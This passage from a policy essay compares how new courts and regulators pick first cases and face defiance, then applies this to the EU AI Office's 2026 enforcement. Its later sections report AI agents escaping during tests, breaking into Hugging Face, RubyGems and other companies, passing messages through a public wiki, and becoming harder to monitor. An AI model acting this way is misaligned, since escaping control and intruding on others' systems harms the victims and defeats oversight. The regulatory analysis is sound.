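| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Tribunal cancelled it in 2023, and a higher one revived the case in October 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
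| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more if violations continued |

The fines in the four EU countries come to about €96 million, and none of the authorities has announced collecting any of it. Clearview says that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it. It filed no objection in the Netherlands, but it went to court in Britain, where it had a chance of winning. The first tribunal agreed that Clearview's work for foreign police fell outside British data-protection law. The higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back.

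American courts traditionally refuse to collect foreign governments' fines, so European regulators cannot rely on them to collect from Clearview. The company has been less able to ignore claims in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement of privacy claims that gave the people suing a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then valued at about $52 million.

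European authorities succeeded against some of Clearview's users. Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview illegally. If the company is right that it has no EU customers, regulators closed its European market without collecting a fine from it. But it could still keep Europeans' faces in its database and sell searches elsewhere. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, hoping that executives who travel to Europe would take prosecution more seriously than the company had taken fines.

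Lawyers for 4chan, an American message board known for anonymous and often abusive posts, said it would not pay a fine from Britain's media regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites with British users to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. On 13 October 2025 it imposed its first fine under the Act, £20,000, on 4chan for ignoring requests for information. It added £100 a day for up to 60 days, bringing the maximum to £26,000. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August, arguing that the regulator could not impose British rules on Americans' speech. Ofcom claimed immunity as a public body of a foreign state.

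In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000, mostly for having no age checks to keep children from pornography. 4chan refused to pay that too. A larger fine does not deter a company that expects to pay nothing. In Dyevre's model, 4chan loses almost nothing in a crisis, so it will insist on its position however little it gains. Ofcom's stronger power is to ask a court to order British internet providers to block a site, or payment and advertising firms to stop serving it.

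The two cases don't show that foreign companies generally defy regulators. When Ofcom fined 4chan, it also reported that some file-sharing sites had begun to detect child abuse images and that others had blocked British visitors. Sites with advertisers or paying customers in Britain could lose that income if they defy Ofcom.

### What spreads defiance and what a body can do next

A refusal is more likely to spread when others share the grievance. Several Southern African leaders could imagine a court questioning their own land policies, whereas few West African governments wanted to defend the torture of a journalist. A refusal also spreads more easily when the first to refuse supplies an argument that others can reuse, as Germany's constitutional court did. Clearview's argument that it has no presence in Europe is even easier for other foreign companies to reuse, because it depends only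 on where their offices are.

Others are less likely to join in defying a body when they have their own reasons to want it to last. Uganda's president hoped to lead a future East African federation, so he had a reason to resist Kenya. Jackson feared South Carolina more than he disliked the Supreme Court. A regulator can look for such interests before it issues an order. The EU's fine on X in December 2025 angered the American government, but it gave European governments a reason to defend the Commission.

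When a decision is defied, an oversight body should usually leave it standing. In 2012 the ECOWAS judges declined The Gambia's request to set aside their rulings, so the journalists' claims were still valid when a friendlier government took office five years later. The judges continued to condemn clear abuses but turned down requests to stretch their powers. In public speeches, they also urged governments to comply. This approach probably led to fewer new refusals without accepting the old ones.

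The SADC judges made the refusal to comply worse by referring it to leaders who were unlikely to act. When a court asks for help and doesn't get it, everyone can see that it lacks support. The judges would have been safer finding out privately what those leaders would do before making the second referral.

When a party refuses to pay, a body can also collect the money from someone else who will. When Poland did not pay fines that the European Court of Justice had imposed in a dispute about disciplining judges, the Commission deducted more than €300 million from EU payments due to Poland. The Commission makes no payments to Clearview from which it could deduct a fine. But the farmers' lawyers in South Africa, the Swedish regulator and Ofcom could all act without the cooperation of the party that had refused, because a court willing to help them had power over property, customers or internet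 providers.

These methods have limits against a determined government. Versteeg concludes that courts can do little to resist a sustained attack by politicians, because those same politicians must carry out any ruling against it. In Poland, the government refused to publish some of the constitutional court's decisions, which under Polish law kept them from taking effect. An AI regulator should therefore publish its own decisions and control its own website, a small protection that would be hard to add later.

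OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers in Europe, so they would lose far more by openly defying a decision than Clearview did. The AI Office would have more trouble with a developer that has no offices there and releases its model for anyone to download. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company willing to ignore a fine could ignore that duty too. The Commission could order the model off the European market, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. European companies that host the model or build products on it would be more likely to obey the Commission.

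## How new regulators have used their first cases

OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to fight the AI Office in court than to defy it openly. Most regulators face opponents like this. If a company persuades a judge to annul an order, the regulator looks about as weak as a court whose ruling a government has ignored.

### Which lessons from courts carry over

A regulator opens its own cases, so case selection is even more useful to it than to a court. But some regulators have little control over which cases they take. Until a 2007 reform, Poland's competition office could rarely drop a complaint from a business, so complainants in effect chose its cases. The office found no breach in 80% of the cases that businesses had requested, according to the OECD's *Challenges faced by young competition authorities* (2009).

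Regulators can also settle, but a settlement usually binds only the company that signs it. It usually leaves no opinion for later judges to cite, as Chief Justice Marshall's ruling did even though he let Jefferson win. Jamaica's competition agency ended most of its early matters with consent agreements or staff reports, which made it look ineffectual, according to the International Competition Network's *Lessons To Be Learnt From The Experiences Of Young Competition Agencies* (2006).

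Judges hear evidence from two opposing sides, while a regulator often has to get it from the company it suspects. Dutch businesses kept evidence in private homes because they knew that their competition authority could not search there. The advice to find allies who report breaches therefore matters more for regulators than for courts.

The advice to build public support matters less for regulators, at least in court. A supreme court mostly has to worry about politicians, who care what voters think, but a regulator also has to satisfy judges, who are supposed to ignore how popular an order is.

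Losing on appeal does the same damage as defiance, because other companies see that resistance works. It is worse in one way, because a ruling that a government ignores remains valid, whereas annulment cancels the order and the judges' reasons apply to later cases too. However, legislators can see from those reasons exactly what to repair.

Courts seem to rarely overturn the decisions of young competition agencies. In a survey covering 2001 to 2003 that the OECD cites, companies appealed 12.8% of the agencies' decisions on average, and judges reversed 10.4% of those, or about 1.3% of all decisions. But most of the agencies' work was reviewing mergers, much of it routine, and companies have the strongest reason to appeal the decisions that matter most.

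### Young competition agencies

Competition agencies pursue price-fixing cartels and companies that abuse a dominant position, and most also review mergers. Roughly 100 countries set one up in about 25 years, which makes them the largest group of new regulators that researchers can compare. *Lifecycles of Competition Systems* (Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos, 2016) describes three typical paths. Some agencies, such as Venezuela's, rose quickly and then declined. Others, such as Paraguay's, never really started. The most successful, including those of Chile and Mexico, mostly improved slowly.

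Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos advise a new agency to spend its first decades mainly on staff, procedures and knowledge, and to open only cases its staff can finish. Most agencies spend at least ten years defending their powers in court. In Mexico, judges routinely halted the agency's work over procedural errors. Portugal's agency arrived for its first surprise inspection with a warrant for the wrong address, because the company had moved across the street. It returned some days later with a new warrant and found nothing useful, perhaps because the company had removed the evidence.

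The International Competition Network, through which these agencies share experience, got 20 replies from about 47 agencies for its 2006 survey, and 30 countries answered the OECD's questions in 2009. Together with Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos's research, they give a picture of early choices and their results:

| Country | Early choice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Opened up television coverage of football matches | Millions of fans saw a benefit, and the public came to see the agency's work as meaningful |
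| Netherlands | Prosecuted a large construction cartel | The staff gained experience early |
| Mexico | Left the dominant telephone company, Telmex, until its second decade | The case fell short of its goals but led to stronger telecoms regulation |
| Jamaica | Concentrated on consumer complaints | Businesses barely understood competition law |
| Pakistan | Challenged several major industries at once | Companies tied the agency up in lawsuits |
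| Zambia | Found a poultry cartel in 1999 | It could not afford to prosecute |

The Czech agency also prosecuted 15 cartels in its first year, because companies had not yet learned to hide them, but these easy cases soon ran out. The Dutch authority says that heavy fines made other companies aware of the law, and the 2006 report recommends such fines to every young agency. This recommendation seems too confident, since a heavy fine also gives a company more reason to appeal, and a new agency may not have the staff to defend the fine.

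The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first attempted too little, like Jamaica's agency, and then too much, like Pakistan's. Critics accused it of wasting its time on trivial matters, so in the 1970s it opened far more ambitious cases than its staff could handle, and many of them collapsed.

The Mexican case is the best evidence for patience. After a Supreme Court decision effectively stopped the agency's cases against anti-competitive conduct, Congress gave it stronger powers in 2006. In 2011 it fined Telcel, the mobile company in the same group as Telmex, about $1 billion, and in 2012 it withdrew the fine in return for lower charges to rival networks. But Mexicans paid high telephone bills in the meantime, and nobody can say how an earlier case would have gone.

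The research has weaknesses. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos relied heavily on interviews with agency heads, and they acknowledge that agency heads sometimes describe their own work too favorably. They had no measure of how often companies obeyed. Kovacic is also a former FTC chair. The surveys let agencies assess their own success. Politics also explains some of the worst declines better than case selection does. Ukraine cut its agency's budget by 70% during a war and an economic crisis, and better first cases are unlikely to have prevented that.

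### Indonesia's anti-corruption commission

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) began with far more power than most competition agencies. It could freeze officials' assets and tap their phones without a judge's permission, according to the Ramon Magsaysay Award Foundation's *Komisi Pemberantasan Korupsi (Corruption Eradication Commission)*. When parliament created it in 2002, an activist said politicians were "inviting a tiger" into their home. The KPK was likely to investigate some of the same politicians who could rewrite its law.

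*From Underdogs to Watchdogs* (Kuris, 2014) compares the KPK with seven similar agencies and describes the "spoiler trap" they face. An agency that pursues powerful people may provoke an attack that destroys it, while one that avoids them looks timid or biased and loses public support. The KPK announced no cases for nearly a year while it recruited staff through open competition, trained investigators and wrote an ethics code. Latvia's agency started faster with weaker controls, and its reputation collapsed when it discovered that two employees had stolen seized assets worth about $300,000.

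The KPK's first major defendant was Abdullah Puteh, the governor of Aceh, a province then under emergency rule. In April 2005 judges sentenced him to ten years in prison over the purchase of a helicopter. The KPK then convicted members of the national election commission. In 2008 it caught a senior prosecutor with $660,000 in bribes and began prosecuting former central bank officials. One of them, Aulia Pohan, was the father-in-law of President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono's son, and judges convicted him in June 2009.

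By the middle of that year the KPK had won all 86 of its cases, according to RSIS's *NTS Bulletin* (2010). The rules explain part of this record. The KPK could not drop a case after formally opening an investigation, so it had a strong reason to open only cases it expected to win. Its cases also went to a special court, where most judges came from outside the career judiciary. But the conviction rate stayed at 100% as the defendants became more powerful, so the KPK did not get its record by avoiding powerful people.

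The police retaliated in 2009. Their chief detective, Susno Duadji, learned that the KPK had tapped his phone and compared the agency to a gecko fighting a crocodile. That October, police detained two commissioners, Bibit Rianto and Chandra Hamzah, on charges that included extortion. The KPK's code required commissioners to record every social meeting, and Kuris says these records showed the charges were groundless. In November the Constitutional Court played recordings of a suspect's brother and officials discussing how to frame the two men. Crowds protested, more than a million people joined a Facebook group supporting the commissioners, and foreign diplomats lobbied the government. The authorities dropped the charges. Police had also arrested the KPK's chair, Antasari Azhar, for murder that May. He had a history of breaking the code, and few people defended him.

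Over the next decade the KPK prosecuted a police general, the chief justice of the Constitutional Court and the speaker of parliament. In January 2015 it named Budi Gunawan a corruption suspect, days after President Joko Widodo had nominated him as police chief. A judge annulled the KPK's decision, and Widodo suspended two commissioners after police accused them of crimes. Widodo withdrew the nomination, but Gunawan became head of state intelligence the following year. *Testing the Limits of Public Integrity* (Umam and Head, 2020) studies two of the KPK's conflicts with senior law enforcement officers and traces resistance against the KPK back to coalitions that formed before Indonesia's democratic reforms and survived them.

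Parliament finally weakened the KPK on 17 September 2019, less than two weeks after taking up the bill. The new law made the KPK's staff civil servants and created a supervisory board whose permission investigators needed for phone taps and searches. The Constitutional Court removed the permission rule in 2021, but that year the KPK dismissed more than 50 employees, including some of its best-known investigators, after a test of their loyalty to the state. The KPK carried out 30 sting operations in 2018 and 7 in 2020. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall, and the KPK still arrested two cabinet ministers in 2020.

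The KPK's popularity saved it in 2009 but not in 2019, although surveys still showed high public trust. In 2009 the police needed a believable criminal charge, and the recordings discredited the one they had. In 2019 politicians needed only votes, and they acted after an election, in parliament's last weeks, with a president who could not run again. The biggest student protests came after the law had passed. The KPK was also more vulnerable because it kept threatening more of the people who controlled its law. By 2024 it had investigated more than 1,500 cases, according to Meilasari-Sugiana, Endro and Negara (2024), who describe a "tremendous backlash" against its sting operations and its exposure of powerful agencies.

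This fits poorly with the tolerance-interval model, which predicts that politicians become more tolerant of a body as it builds a record of success. For an anti-corruption agency, each success also makes more politicians wonder whether they will be investigated next. AI regulators mostly investigate companies, so legislators have less to fear personally, but a developer with enough lobbyists could push back as threatened politicians would.

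Kuris's study can't show whether avoiding powerful people would have worked better, because he studied only agencies that still existed and wrote five years before the KPK lost its independence. All eight agencies had lasted at least ten years, including those in Botswana, Ghana, Lithuania and Mauritius, which kept a lower profile.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The first major federal regulator in the United States, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), lost its most important power in court and got it back from Congress nine years later. Congress created the commission in 1887 to stop railways from overcharging and from favouring some customers over others. The law required rates to be "reasonable and just" but did not explicitly authorise the commission to set them. The commission also had to ask a federal court to enforce any order that a railway ignored.

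Its first chair, Thomas Cooley, was a respected judge who ran it like a court and decided cases one at a time. An early test was a rule against charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. Railways requested many exemptions. In June 1887 the commission ruled that each railway could judge for itself whether its conditions differed, and customers could then challenge the result. Many railways adjusted their rates, especially in the East and Midwest.

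For about ten years, when the Interstate Commerce Commission found a rate too high, it also told the railway what to charge instead. In 1894 it ordered lower rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to several southern cities, and sued when the railways refused to obey. In May 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress would have granted such a large power in plain words if it had meant to. The commission could still find that an old rate had been unreasonable, but it could not set the next one, so a railway could cut the rate by a cent and wait for another complaint.

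That November the justices also made the rule on short journeys nearly useless by accepting competition between railways as a difference in conditions. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that such rulings made the commission "a useless body, for all practical purposes". The railways won 15 of the 16 ICC cases that reached the Supreme Court between 1887 and 1905. They often withheld evidence from the commission and produced it later in court, which made the commission's decisions look careless.

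Cooley's restraint therefore did little to protect the commission. Ten years of setting rates did not help either, because a regulator can't gain a power by using it if judges later decide that the law never granted it. Marshall's claim of judicial review lasted partly because no higher court could reject it. The commission might have done better to ask Congress in 1888 to grant the power explicitly, or to test it early in a small case, when less depended on the answer.

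The Interstate Commerce Commission repeatedly asked Congress for new powers after 1897, with little success until President Theodore Roosevelt took up the cause. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's railway mileage, and farmers and other shippers were angry about rates. The Hepburn Act of that year, which passed the House by 346 votes to 7 and the Senate by 71 to 3, let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint. Its orders now took effect without court action unless a judge suspended them, and a railway that disobeyed could owe $5,000 a day. In 1910 the Supreme Court accepted that judges should not overturn the commission's orders just because they thought them unwise.

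The commission's skill probably had little to do with this recovery, which needed a popular president and angry customers. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that many railway managers also wanted federal regulation because it protected them from ruinous competition and from the states. Their support might explain part of the lopsided vote. But the defeats did help the bill's supporters by showing which powers the old law lacked.

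### Competence as a rival explanation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not choose its most famous case, thalidomide, for publicity. In 1960, managers gave Frances Kelsey, a new medical reviewer, an application to sell the sedative, which was already on sale in Europe. They expected the review to be easy. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, but Kelsey kept rejecting the application as incomplete and asking for better evidence of safety. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

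In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA owes much of its power to its reputation, meaning what audiences such as doctors, companies and legislators believe about its abilities and purposes. He distinguishes technical skill from other parts of a reputation, such as getting results, protecting people and following proper procedures. He also shows that FDA reviewers were already demanding evidence that drugs worked in the 1950s, before the law clearly required it, and that companies often supplied it. On this view, a regulator earns obedience much more by knowing its subject better than others do than by ordering its cases cleverly.

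The theory fits several of the other records. The KPK's year of preparation produced evidence that held up in court, and the Portuguese inspectors failed because they hadn't checked an address. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos advise agencies to start only what their staff can finish, which implies that competence limits the choice of tactics. A technically strong regulator also depends less on the company's cooperation, because it can tell when an answer leaves something out.

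Competence can only be part of the explanation, though. Drug companies obeyed the FDA partly because it decided whether they could sell their next product. The ICC knew railways well and still lost 15 cases, and the KPK's enemies disliked it partly for its skill. Reputation also depends on the audience. In 1988, AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters because they thought its careful reviews kept drugs from dying people, and the agency sped up access.

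Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally skilled agencies that chose their first cases differently, or agencies with similar cases and different skills. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for new regulators. For the AI Office, both explanations lead to the same advice at first, since an office with few technical staff should hire more of them and avoid cases it can't understand. They lead to different advice about a case that its engineers could prove but whose legal basis is doubtful.

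### Whether it is fair to start with weaker targets

Starting with winnable cases can mean starting with companies that can't fight back. If two companies break the same rule, the one with fewer lawyers may be the one that gets fined. Critics of the KPK, Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, often called this *tebang pilih*, or selective felling. It also produces bad precedents, because a small company may not argue its case well, and the regulator will then use the result against other companies.

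Courts in the United States and the EU mostly accept selective enforcement, so a company that broke the rules usually can't escape liability by pointing to others that weren't pursued. Wong (2019), in *Advice for New and Young Competition Agencies*, says that no agency will ever have the resources to pursue every breach. A regulator can fairly prefer a case because the evidence is good or the rule is clear, but not because the company can't afford a defence, which has nothing to do with what the company did.

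A regulator whose first case is against a start-up can check its motives by asking whether it would still bring the case if it had enough staff to bring every case. It can also publish its criteria in advance, keep the first fine modest and pursue the next large company that does the same thing. If it never pursues the large company, critics who called the first case unfair were right. Fairness also has a practical benefit, because other large developers learn little from watching a start-up comply.

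### When waiting costs more than losing

Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos think it takes 20 to 25 years to tell whether a competition agency has succeeded. AI developers replace their models within months, and some harms, such as a large theft or a death, can't be reversed. If an AI regulator develops its procedures at a pace that suits the cement industry, the products they were designed to investigate could be obsolete by the time the procedures work well.

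This objection rests partly on a misreading of the advice. The 20 to 25 years are how long observers should wait before judging an agency, and Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos say that a new agency needs some enforcement from early on to be credible. An agency can also hire experienced people, as Singapore did when it recruited senior staff from abroad, although its agency still took three years to issue its first cartel decision. The objection is correct that time matters more in a field that moves quickly.

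The table uses invented numbers to compare the expected benefit of bringing a case now with that of preparing for a year first. In this example, a company's conduct does 4 points of harm a month, and a win would stop it immediately. The regulator has a 40% chance of winning now, or 70% after a year of preparation. A loss would reduce its authority by 30 points.

| Situation | Act now | Wait a year |
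|---|---|---|
| The conduct would last 36 months | 39.6 | 58.2 |
| The conduct would last 18 months | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| It would last 36 months, with a 10% chance of a disaster costing 500 points in the first year | 59.6 | 58.2 |

Waiting is clearly better for conduct that lasts three years. If the company will abandon the conduct after 18 months anyway, the regulator should act now, although it will probably lose. A small chance of disaster also favors acting now, because a case that starts a year later can't prevent a disaster during that year. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the months or years it takes to win a real case. A regulator that can order a temporary halt while the case continues should usually do so first.

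South Africa's competition authorities took on a hard case early, over the price of AIDS drugs. In October 2003, about four years after the authorities began work, the investigating commission accused GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim of abusing their dominance. The OECD notes that a strict competition analysis might not have found the pricing unlawful. But patients were dying, and both companies settled within two months, agreeing to let other manufacturers make cheaper versions. The commission had strong allies in the activists who had brought the complaint, and the companies had good reason to avoid a public trial over drug prices. A regulator with a weak legal theory can still get a settlement when the company has more to lose from a hearing than the regulator does.

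Taking the hardest case early also makes sense when delay strengthens the other side, as it did while the railways merged. The public can misread inaction, too. In Jamaica, a new cable television company bought up its rivals and prices rose. The agency had no power over mergers, but the public took its silence for unwillingness to act. Bringing a case and losing it would at least have shown people what was missing from the law.

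Losing a case does less damage if legislators are likely to repair the law. Mexico's agency and the ICC both got their powers back, but the ICC waited nine years, long enough for several generations of AI models. A regulator that expects to lose should therefore know beforehand who would propose the amendment and who would vote for it. It can also combine its riskier claim with an easier one, such as a failure to supply documents, so that judges who reject its reading of the law can still uphold part of the order.

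## The first enforcement choices of AI regulators

In its first year of supervision, the EU AI Office could not fine anyone and mainly talked to developers. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act's duties for these providers took effect that August. According to EUbusiness, the office planned to spend the next year helping providers comply, especially those that had signed.

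The cooperative year had mixed results. One of the simplest duties is to publish a summary of a model's training data, yet by August 2026 many developers had supplied little or no information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI did tell the office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

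| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin, but the Commission cannot yet fine them |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints a Scientific Panel of 60 experts to advise the office |
| 2 August 2026 | The powers to investigate and fine take effect |
| 24 August 2026 | The office sends its first formal requests for information |
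| 11 September 2026 | A Commission spokesman says it could recall models in extreme cases |
| October 2026 | The office sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents |
| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal cases may open that month or in January |

Sources give different dates for the first requests. Mätzler gives 24 August. In an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This rules out 1 September, the date in some later reports. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) carried a public statement by Virkkunen on that day.

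The requests went to more than 30 companies, and the office's evaluation unit had 36 people, or about one for each company. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counts 38 additional staff. Both figures are far below the 160 supervisors that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office also enforces the Act's transparency rules and bans for AI products built on their maker's own model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

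### Who received the first requests

Under the August requests, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected those models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they followed the rules on copyright and training data.

Virkkunen said that some providers received no safety request because the office had been in close contact with them for months. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) also reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the office informally. This gives companies a reason to contact the office early. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose agents had broken into other organisations, were in contact with the office and received formal requests about the break-ins only in October.

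By then more incidents had become public. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service. That day the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned recalls. A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

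The Commission took a risk by threatening a recall before it had opened any cases. A recall would also hurt the European companies that had built products on the model, so developers may doubt that the Commission would order one. If they are right, they will take its next threat less seriously.

The office's questions have since become more specific. In late November Uuk relayed a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, and had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Answers to these questions are much easier to check against other evidence than a general description of a company's safety practices.

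### What the office can do

| Article of the AI Act | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The company chooses what to hand over, and gaps can be hard to spot |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The office needs insufficient information under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |
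| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company can respond first, and EU judges can cancel the fine |

The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. According to Euractiv, the Commission starts with a request that carries no penalty for silence. If the company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request that does carry one. Mätzler says the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits this first stage.

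The Commission can fine a company for past conduct without evaluating a model, but it has to evaluate the model before ordering the company to reduce a systemic risk. That evaluation takes technical staff and time, and the company may have replaced the model by the time it is finished. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that providers can claim to have shut a model down and switched to another. He suggests looking at what would prevent the next incident, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. Such an order would still make sense after the developer had changed models.

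### Whether the Act covers testing

The agents escaped during testing, and the AI Act leaves out much of what happens before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts have no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models.

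The Commission reads the law as requiring providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. This is sensible safety policy, because a model can be dangerous before anyone can buy it. But this reading does not bind EU judges, and it leaves open how the law treats a model that its developer never intends to sell.

This gap matters because OpenAI's report found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The Act's preamble partly supports this. It exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A lab that uses an internal model to build the next model it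 sells might fail the first condition. But the preamble only helps judges interpret the law, and they could read "essential" narrowly.

The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions," which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. The office could argue that a test became real-world testing once an agent reached the internet, but an escape is not deliberate.

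The office has a better argument if a released model took part. Stan reported in July that two OpenAI models had broken out and that one was Sol, its flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had duties for it regardless of the research model's status. Before the office decides how broadly to read the Act, it should establish which models took part in each incident and whether they were on sale at the time. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If so, a win against OpenAI might not clarify much about the duties of the next developer whose unreleased model escapes.

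### The fine on X and the political setting

The Commission recently learned how the American government can react to a case against an American company. On 5 December 2025, after a two-year case, it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million. This was the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission chose three fairly narrow breaches: X had sold the blue check marks that once showed that an account was genuine, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission left the more contentious questions about illegal content and disinformation for later.

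American officials called the fine censorship anyway. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it as an attack on the American people. On 16 December the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law, and four campaigners from entering the United States. X challenged the fine in court in February 2026.

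The Commission chose its case much as the research on courts recommends, but this did little to calm the reaction because foreign politicians interpreted the case in their own way. The tolerance-interval model covers only politicians who can attack the court directly. The American government cannot amend the AI Act, but it can impose tariffs on the countries whose governments can amend it. McNeil reported in July 2026 that recent antitrust fines on American technology companies had annoyed Trump.

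American anger has not stopped the Commission. It opened an investigation of X's chatbot, Grok, in January 2026, and McNeil reports billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in a single week of July. But the Commission is most experienced in competition law.

Cases about escaped agents should be harder to present as censorship because they concern break-ins. One of the victims, Hugging Face, is an American company, and California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the same attack. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that concerns about AI helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November. The American government could still object, but it would have to explain why Europe may not investigate an attack that an American state is already suing over.

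The Commission also wants the developers' help. On 16 September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading labs together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a pause. Officials who want OpenAI and Anthropic to attend may prefer to delay the cases until after the meeting. Benifei told Soares that the Commission must give the office political backing as well as money and expertise.

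The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Legislators did not postpone the office's powers over general-purpose models, which is mildly encouraging, though they agreed the text before the summer's break-ins became public.

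Most national regulators can offer the office little help. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was the previous August.

### Three possible first cases compared

The cautious advice from research on courts can be tested on three cases the office might bring first. In the first, a provider ignores a request for information. In the second, a provider has not produced documents the Act requires, such as the summary of its training data. The third concerns the agents that broke into outside organisations.

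The ratings below are the author's rough judgments. Each case scores 0 to 3 on each of the four factors that affect how much governments will tolerate. Higher scores mean more tolerance, so a case that governments care little about scores high on salience.

| Possible first case | Salience | Clear precedent | Public opinion | Diffuse support | Total | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Low |
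| Missing documents | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Low to medium |
| Agent incidents | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | High |

An ignored request for information makes a good first case because few ministers would defend the company. The Commission also has precedents from competition law, such as the €110 million fine it imposed on Facebook in 2017 for giving misleading information during the review of its WhatsApp takeover. A missing training-data summary matters more than an ignored request, because publishers and musicians want to know whether developers used their work. The breach is clear if there is no summary, but if the summary lacks detail, judges will have to decide for the first time how much the Act requires.

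The agent incidents score 0 on salience because governments care a great deal about both the risk and the companies. This makes governments harder to satisfy whichever way the office decides, and they might turn against it if it did nothing. Public opinion is the only factor that favours this case. Diffuse support is equally low for all three cases because it is support for the office itself rather than for any one case.

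Adding the scores treats the four factors as equally important, an assumption that is not part of the model. The totals also leave out how much other companies would learn from a win. The next table, also with invented numbers, adds this by comparing how much authority the office would gain by winning in court with how much it would lose by losing.

| Possible first case | Chance of winning | Gain from a win | Loss from a defeat | Expected gain |
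|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | 90% | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Missing documents | 80% | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Agent incidents | 45% | 60 | 40 | 5 |

On these numbers, the missing documents make the best first case, but only by a small margin. The agent case would be the better choice if its chance of winning were above 49% instead of 45%, and nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. If a win also prevented future break-ins worth 20 points, the agent case would be better at any chance above about 41%. Starting with the documents case is therefore right only if the legal doubts about the agent case are serious, which is why it matters so much whether a released model took part.

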